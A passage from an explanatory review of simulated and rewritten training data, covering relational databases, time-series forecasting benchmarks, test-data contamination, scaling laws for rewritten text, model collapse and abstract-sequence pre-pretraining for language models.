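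This result conflicts with the PluRel study less than it seems to. The simulated data that beat real data included a real schema. Simulated databases without one did worse than real ones in the first group and roughly matched them in the second, much like the even split on yes-or-no answers in the PluRel study. Abolhasani and Ganapathy did not test numerical answers, on which PluRel's simulated data did worst. Their "real" networks also relied on simulation, because TabICL, which made every forecast, learned from simulated tables.

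Their conclusion that the order of training matters is less certain. Each stage could run for up to 100,000 steps, so a network with three stages could train for three times as long as one trained on the same kinds of data shuffled together. The shuffled networks also used only 1,400 of the 9,143 databases with artificial schemas. Abolhasani and Ganapathy argue that extra training cannot explain the gain because every stage followed the same stopping rule, but that rule does not make the total amount of training equal. Unlike the PluRel study, they did not try ending with real data.

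Researchers can also avoid simulating databases by using a program that flattens a linked database into a single table, for example by adding a column to the patient table with each patient's number of visits. A network trained on simulated single tables can then make the forecasts. Prior Labs reports that its system built on TabPFN-3 did better on the RelBench tasks than pre-trained networks designed for linked databases. However, a network trained separately for each task did better still, especially when the answers were categories. Prior Labs ran this comparison itself and took some competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled tests.

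### Time series

A time series is a record of one quantity over time, such as a shop's daily sales. Developers can collect many real series, so there is a stronger alternative to simulated data here than there is for linked databases.

*From Tables to Time* (2025) showed that a network could forecast time series without having trained on any. Its method, TabPFN-TS, turns a series into a table with one row for each point in time. The columns describe the date, and the recorded value is the target. TabPFN version 2 then predicts the values for future dates. Its forecasts were competitive with those of specialised models.

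Prior Labs made the next version, TabPFN-TS-3, by training TabPFN-3 further on simulated time series. The table shows its results in May 2026 on fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks. Skill measures the improvement over a simple forecast that repeats the values from the previous season. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins against other models.

| Model | Real series in training | Skill | Win rate | Tasks with possible leakage |
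|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 47.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | No | 43.1% | 73.6% | 0% |
| TiRex | Yes | 42.6% | 83.4% | 1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Yes | 42.2% | 78.6% | 10% |

Chronos-2 is clearly ahead in both skill and win rate. TabPFN-TS-3 came second in skill but fourth in win rate. Prior Labs points out that tiny differences on a few tasks can change the win rate considerably. The gap in skill between second and fourth place is also less than one percentage point, so neither measure settles the order of these three models.

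The results show that a model can forecast well without training on real series. They do not show what real series would add, because Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS-3 differ in design as well as training data. TabPFN-TS-3 also took 235 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2. Training on simulated data does not guarantee a good result, since TabICLv2 reached a skill of only 30.8%.

### Memorised answers

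The real data used to train a model may include some of the data used to test it. The fev-bench results show possible overlap between training and test data for 10% of the tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for another model, Moirai-2.0.

The benefit of such overlap is hard to measure because only data recorded after a model's release is certain to be new to it, and recent data may be harder or easier to forecast for other reasons. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) avoids this problem by adding copies of chosen series to the training data and counting how many copies it takes to improve the forecasts noticeably. The study treats a small effect as specific to time series models, whereas in language models even a single copy of the test data can improve the score.

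Removing the test data from training may still not be enough. A model trained on later news could have learned that an industry did well in a certain year, even if it never saw the test company's results. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026), a study from November, tested this with language models that turn transcripts of companies' calls with investors into lists of numbers. A simple formula then uses these numbers to forecast the earnings surprise, the difference between a company's earnings and what analysts expected.

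The study compared models trained only on text available at the time with models trained on text up to 2024. When the forecast used only the transcript, the later models raised the correlation between forecasts and outcomes by 0.0134 in one family of models and 0.0155 in another. Both gains were too large to be likely by chance. When the forecast also used other information, the gain in the first family shrank to 0.0044.

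The gain was about as large for calls missing from the training text (0.0126) as for those included (0.0135). This suggests that the later models had learned about later events in general, although the sample was so small that the gain on the missing calls could have been zero. If this explanation is right, a fair test on past earnings has to exclude all later text from training, not only the test calls.

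Such gains are small, but researchers often choose between forecasting methods based on small differences. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) warns that macroeconomics has too little data for accuracy comparisons to reveal an advantage of a few percent. Telling a language model to ignore what it learned in training does not solve the problem. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) found that models still recalled past economic figures after such instructions, and could often work out hidden names and dates from the context.

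Simulated pre-training avoids the problem. A generator that contains no market history cannot teach a network which companies did well in 2024. Huang's test of TabFM on past earnings is therefore free of this bias, even though developers use real benchmarks to choose their generators. This makes the measured accuracy more trustworthy but does not improve the forecasts. A hospital whose 200 records have never left the building already faces little risk that a model has memorised them, so it benefits mainly from being able to trust published scores when it chooses a model.

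### What real data adds

In most of these tests, real and simulated data complement each other. Simulated data comes closest to replacing real data for single tables, where networks trained only on simulations lead the benchmarks. For linked databases, the best networks were trained on both, and the best forecaster on fev-bench had also trained on real series.

Real data can add meaningful column names. A doctor knows that a column called "creatinine" concerns the kidneys, but PluRel's columns have names like "feature_1" and "feature_2". The network in the PluRel study takes these names as input. Pre-training on simulated data made it worse on four of the 18 tasks, and Kothapalli and colleagues note that in earlier research the network had also done worse on these tasks when it could not use the names. On one of them, predicting clicks on advertisements, AUC fell from 0.547 to 0.479, which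 is worse than guessing.

Names cannot explain the gains of Real-TabPFN and FTFM, because these networks do not use them. If longer tables do not account for all of the gains, the rest must come from the values. Real measurements have typical distributions and relationships that generator designers may not know about or may fail to reproduce. Tao and colleagues tried to copy one such property, the stronger correlations between real columns, and made their network worse. With real tables, nobody has to identify these properties one by one.

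Grabocka notes that networks built on language models can use column names but have not yet matched the best networks designed for tables on standard tests. Column names may matter more for a hospital with 200 records than for the larger tables in those tests, because the hospital has less data from which to learn the relationships the names suggest.

Real data also contains patterns specific to a field. When Abolhasani and Ganapathy trained Griffin on the SAP sales schema before the artificial schemas, AUC rose by 0.076 and 0.031 on their two sets of commercial tasks, but by about 0.01 or less on the other two sets. The extra stage also added training, but more training alone would not explain why the commercial tasks gained most. The schema came from a real business, while PluRel supplied the values. A hospital could likewise give a generator's developers the structure of its database without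 sharing any patient's record.

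## Language models and rewritten text

Developers of language models can draw on hundreds of trillions of tokens of public text, but as compute grows, they will eventually run out. They can then train on the same text again, combine several models, or have a model rewrite the text. All of these methods start from real documents, unlike simulated datasets, which a program generates. In language, the closest counterpart to simulated datasets is abstract generated sequences, such as random strings of brackets. Some researchers train a model on these sequences before training it on real text.

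### More compute on the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025) asked how best to use unlimited compute with only 200 million tokens of web text. Repeated passes over the text lowered the loss on new web pages at first, but after too many passes the loss rose because the networks were fitting accidental details of the training pages. Larger networks had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

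Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting such details, largely solved this. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, as a prior centred on zero does to an estimated slope. The largest networks did best with over 30 times the usual weight decay. The loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, towards a limit of 3.43 estimated from a fitted curve.

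An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged, got below that floor. Three networks of 300 million weights each did better together than the formula predicts for a single network of any size. The fitted floor for an ensemble with unlimited members was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when each member trained for longer with less weight decay, probably because averaging cancels some of the extra overfitting.

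Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these techniques. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. But much of the benefit is achievable in practice, since a single network of 300 million weights, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

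According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), repeated text continues to teach the network something but also causes overfitting, which grows faster than the ratio of network size to unique text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues tried a different form of regularisation that randomly masks text during training. They estimate that it helps as much as having 30% more unique text.

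### A scaling law for rewritten text

Rewriting gives the network new wording instead of the same sentences again. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used models that turn a web page into a mathematical explanation, a set of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. To find out how much rewriting is worthwhile, they fitted a scaling law for a network with N weights trained on D tokens. R is the share of those tokens that is rewritten, and T is the number of real tokens available:

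L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The loss L is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model. The term A/N^α is the error due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

E(R) is the loss floor, which in this law depends on the share of rewritten text:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

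The formula divides the test text into a part that natural text covers better, of size λₙ, and a part that rewrites cover better, of size λₛ. The number ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the first part, and ρₛ measures how well natural text covers the second. Raising R makes the λₙ term worse and the λₛ term better, so a mixture can give the lowest floor. With the published values for Paloma, a test set of 16 kinds of text, the floor is 0.806 without rewrites, 0.730 with 10% rewrites, 0.723 with 33% and 0.790 with rewrites alone. Using 10% rewrites therefore gives over 90% of the possible reduction in the floor.

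F is a penalty for repetition:

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

Here (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the real text, and the penalty is zero up to one full pass. P sets the size of the penalty, and s sets how much rewritten text reduces it.

Rewriting also uses compute, so Roberts and colleagues include it in the budget. For a rewriter with Nᵣ weights, the total is

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

The 6ND operations are for training the network. For each rewritten token, the rewriter uses about 2Nᵣ operations to read the original and 2Nᵣ to write the new version. This estimate assumes a rewrite is as long as its source and leaves out the operations used to train the rewriter.

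In the first experiment, real text was plentiful and the rewriter was SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights. With 3 × 10¹⁸ operations available, the best network size under the fitted law is about 290 million weights, and rewriting a token takes four times as much computation as training on it. With 10²² operations, the best size is 22 billion weights, and rewriting adds only about 5% to the computation needed to train on a token. The best share of rewritten text therefore rises from under 10% to 32%. It would hardly rise further on Paloma, because the floor is lowest at a share of 33%.

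Roberts and colleagues tested the forecast by training four networks with 22 billion weights, using 33 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The network trained on 32% rewritten text had the lowest loss, within 1.1% of the prediction. The amount of real text this saves is less certain. A network trained on natural text alone would need five times as many tokens to match this network under one version of the fit, and twelve times as many (interval 6 to 45) under another.

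The network trained on a mixture with 32% rewritten text beat its rewriter, SmolLM2, on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, although SmolLM2 had used about ten times as much training compute. The network trained only on natural text already beat SmolLM2 on six of those ten, so rewriting accounts for the other four. SmolLM2 still had the lowest average loss over all 16 kinds, at 0.972, compared with 0.983 for the mixture and 1.061 for natural text alone.

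### Rewriting without a stronger model

The developer of the most capable model has no better model to do the rewriting. Roberts and colleagues simulated this with 5 billion real tokens and networks of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights. For each size, they trained a rewriter of that size on one pass over the real text. They then taught it to rewrite using 4,000 examples, totalling 7 million tokens, from a stronger model, GLM-5.2.

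As the budget grew, rewriting became more useful. For the largest network, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13%, with enough compute for three passes over the real text, to 71%, with enough for 24. By the cost formula, the 71% mixture consists of fewer than five passes over the real text and about 58 billion tokens of rewrites. The table compares the results at the largest budget:

| Training text for the network with 3 billion weights | Loss on Paloma |
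|---|---|
| Real text only, 24 passes | 1.512 |
| Real text only, stopped at the best point | 1.241 |
| Rewritten text only | 1.264 |
| 71% rewritten, 29% real | about 1.165 |

At all four network sizes, the best mixture of real and rewritten text beat the best run on real text alone. Mixtures also did better on mathematics and code at every compute budget. On question answering, however, the smallest network did best without rewrites at all but one budget, and the largest benefited from them only once it had enough compute for more than six passes.

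The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of rewriting, because Roberts and colleagues took their training settings from a small network trained on fresh text. The stronger regularisation that Kim and colleagues recommend might have made repetition more competitive. Rewriting also helped less when the original text came from DCLM, a different collection of web pages, so the best shares depend on the source.

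### What a rewriter adds

Rewriting can add only facts that the documents or the rewriter already contain, by the data processing inequality. The rewriter, SmolLM2, had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including collections of code and mathematics that were not in the web pages. Its rewrites reduced the loss on programming languages from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the average improvement on Paloma. On separate tests of mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text eventually reached 100%. Part of the apparent saving in real text therefore comes from real text that SmolLM2 had already used.

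This explanation hardly applies to the rewriters trained on 5 billion tokens, because apart from the GLM-5.2 examples, they had learned only from text that the final network was also trained on. Their rewrites probably help because a network trained on many wordings of the same fact gains less from memorising any one sentence.

Using a more capable rewriter also had a limited effect. A network with 1 billion weights closed about half of the gap between the two sizes when it learned only from the 3-billion-weight model's rewrites, but at most 22% of the gap when it learned from the best mixtures of real and rewritten text.

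If the hospital had a model rewrite each of its 200 discharge letters 12 times, a language model trained on the rewrites might learn the letters' contents better. But the 2,400 new letters would still describe the same 200 patients, so they could not make an estimate of the complication rate more precise. An analyst who counted them as separate cases would badly understate the uncertainty.

Several rewrites of one document can be more useful when they are joined together. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods on 200 million real tokens with a network of 300 million weights. The first joins up to 32 rewrites and the original into one long document. The second splits the original into sections and inserts generated explanations of how each section leads to the next. The last column below shows how many times as much real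 text the standard training would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random masking (Xu and colleagues) | about 1.3-fold |
| 32 separate rewrites per document | 1.48-fold |
| 32 rewrites joined into a long document | 1.64-fold |
| 32 explanations inserted into the document | 1.80-fold |
| Regularisation, larger networks and ensembles, without limit on compute | 5.17-fold |

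These gains have different baselines. The 5.17-fold gain is an extrapolated limit compared with ordinary training, whereas the three rewriting methods improve on a single network that already had strong regularisation. The rewriting methods also relied on Llama 3.1 8B, an outside model trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Combining rewriting with ensembles improved the results further.

Training sets for language models have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If a 1.80-fold gain carried over to the largest models, it would delay the shortage of text by about eight months, while a 5.17-fold gain would delay it by just under two years.

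### Model collapse

Models trained on rewritten text learn from the output of other models. Researchers warned in 2023 and 2024 that such training could ruin models, a decline they called model collapse. In the experiments behind the strongest warnings, the first model learned from real data, and each later model learned only from the output of the one before it.

This is harmful because random errors accumulate. Suppose the hospital estimates its patients' average age from 200 records, generates 200 artificial ages around that average, discards the real ones and estimates the average again. Each repetition adds a new random error of the same size, so the tenth estimate has ten times the variance of the first.

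Now suppose the hospital keeps all the earlier records, real and artificial, and adds 200 artificial ones in each round. The new records make up half of the data in the second round, a third in the third and so on, so their errors count for less and less. Relative to the first estimate, the variance becomes

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than delaying it.

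*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) was more pessimistic, finding that mixing in real data generally does not prevent the harm unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. But it kept the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaced a real one, whereas a developer who has run out of text has no more real examples to add. The law by Roberts and colleagues is consistent with both results. If the test text came from the same source as the real training text, the floor would be lowest without rewrites, but rewrites could still reduce the total loss by avoiding repetition.

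*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) also disputes that real data must remain a fixed share of the total. When data accumulates, the real share falls towards zero, but the error stays bounded. A survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), still considers collapse inevitable for models trained repeatedly on synthetic data alone and lists keeping the real data among the remedies.

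Roberts and colleagues avoid the conditions that caused collapse because they start every rewrite from a real document, and their best mixtures include the original documents. PFNs also avoid those conditions because they train on tables generated by a fixed program rather than by an earlier network.

### Abstract sequences before real text

Training on cellular automata is the closest parallel to PFN training. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes by a fixed rule, like the rows of cells that Finzi and colleagues simulated. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated each sequence with a new rule, a small neural network with random weights. To predict how the grid will change, the language model has to infer the rule from the earlier steps, as a PFN infers a rule from the visible rows of a table. After this stage, the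 model trains on real text as usual.

Other researchers use simpler sequences. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) had models sort lists, merge them or remove duplicates. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested bracket strings and other sequences on networks with up to 7 billion weights.

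| Study | Sequences | Weights | Saving in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Brackets | 1 billion | 33% of 1.6 billion tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | Operations on lists | about 124 million | 45% of 655 million tokens |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 3 billion | up to 38% of 98 billion tokens |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Brackets | 3 billion | at least 25% of 84 billion tokens |

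The training totals in the first and third rows include the abstract tokens, so the savings in real text are slightly larger than shown. Jiang and colleagues needed only about 2 million abstract tokens to save almost 300 million tokens of web text. Their savings were smaller for code (33%) and mathematics (14%).

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured their saving by average benchmark score. The network scored 62.3 after 63 billion real tokens with the bracket training and 62.0 after 84 billion without it. The bracket training took about 1% of the compute. It did not reliably improve grammar, although Hu and colleagues had reported that it did. It did help the network find and copy information from earlier in a text. The effect depended heavily on the type of sequence. Training on removing duplicates from lists, one of the most useful tasks for Jiang and colleagues, lowered the average score by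 7.2 points.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, which found no advantage at equal compute, suggests that some of the reported savings come from weak baselines. It reproduced one of the experiments with cellular automata and found that the abstract training improved perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 5.4%. Making the random starting values of the token representations about 50 times smaller improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the abstract training disappeared.

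With well-chosen starting values, abstract sequences still helped when they were added to training on 50 or 100 million real tokens instead of replacing it. At 1 billion real tokens, they no longer helped. Yamaguchi and colleagues found gains with far more text, but they measured benchmark scores and did not vary the starting values. Repeating their experiment with several sets of starting values would show how many of the 21 billion tokens they really saved.

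Loss on ordinary text may also miss some benefits. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained small language models to keep track of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to be removed. The stack sequences made up about 1% of the training tokens. The models were no better at predicting text, but after further training they scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several dependent steps. The gain disappeared when items were removed in the order they were added, or when the stack training came after the real text.

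Abstract training is harder to use for language than for tables. A PFN's weights stay fixed when it receives a real table, but a language model has to learn most of its facts by changing its weights, which can erase what it learned before. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, models began to lose their skill at the abstract sequences as soon as training on real text started. Mixing the sequences in throughout training preserved the skill but did not significantly improve predictions of real text.
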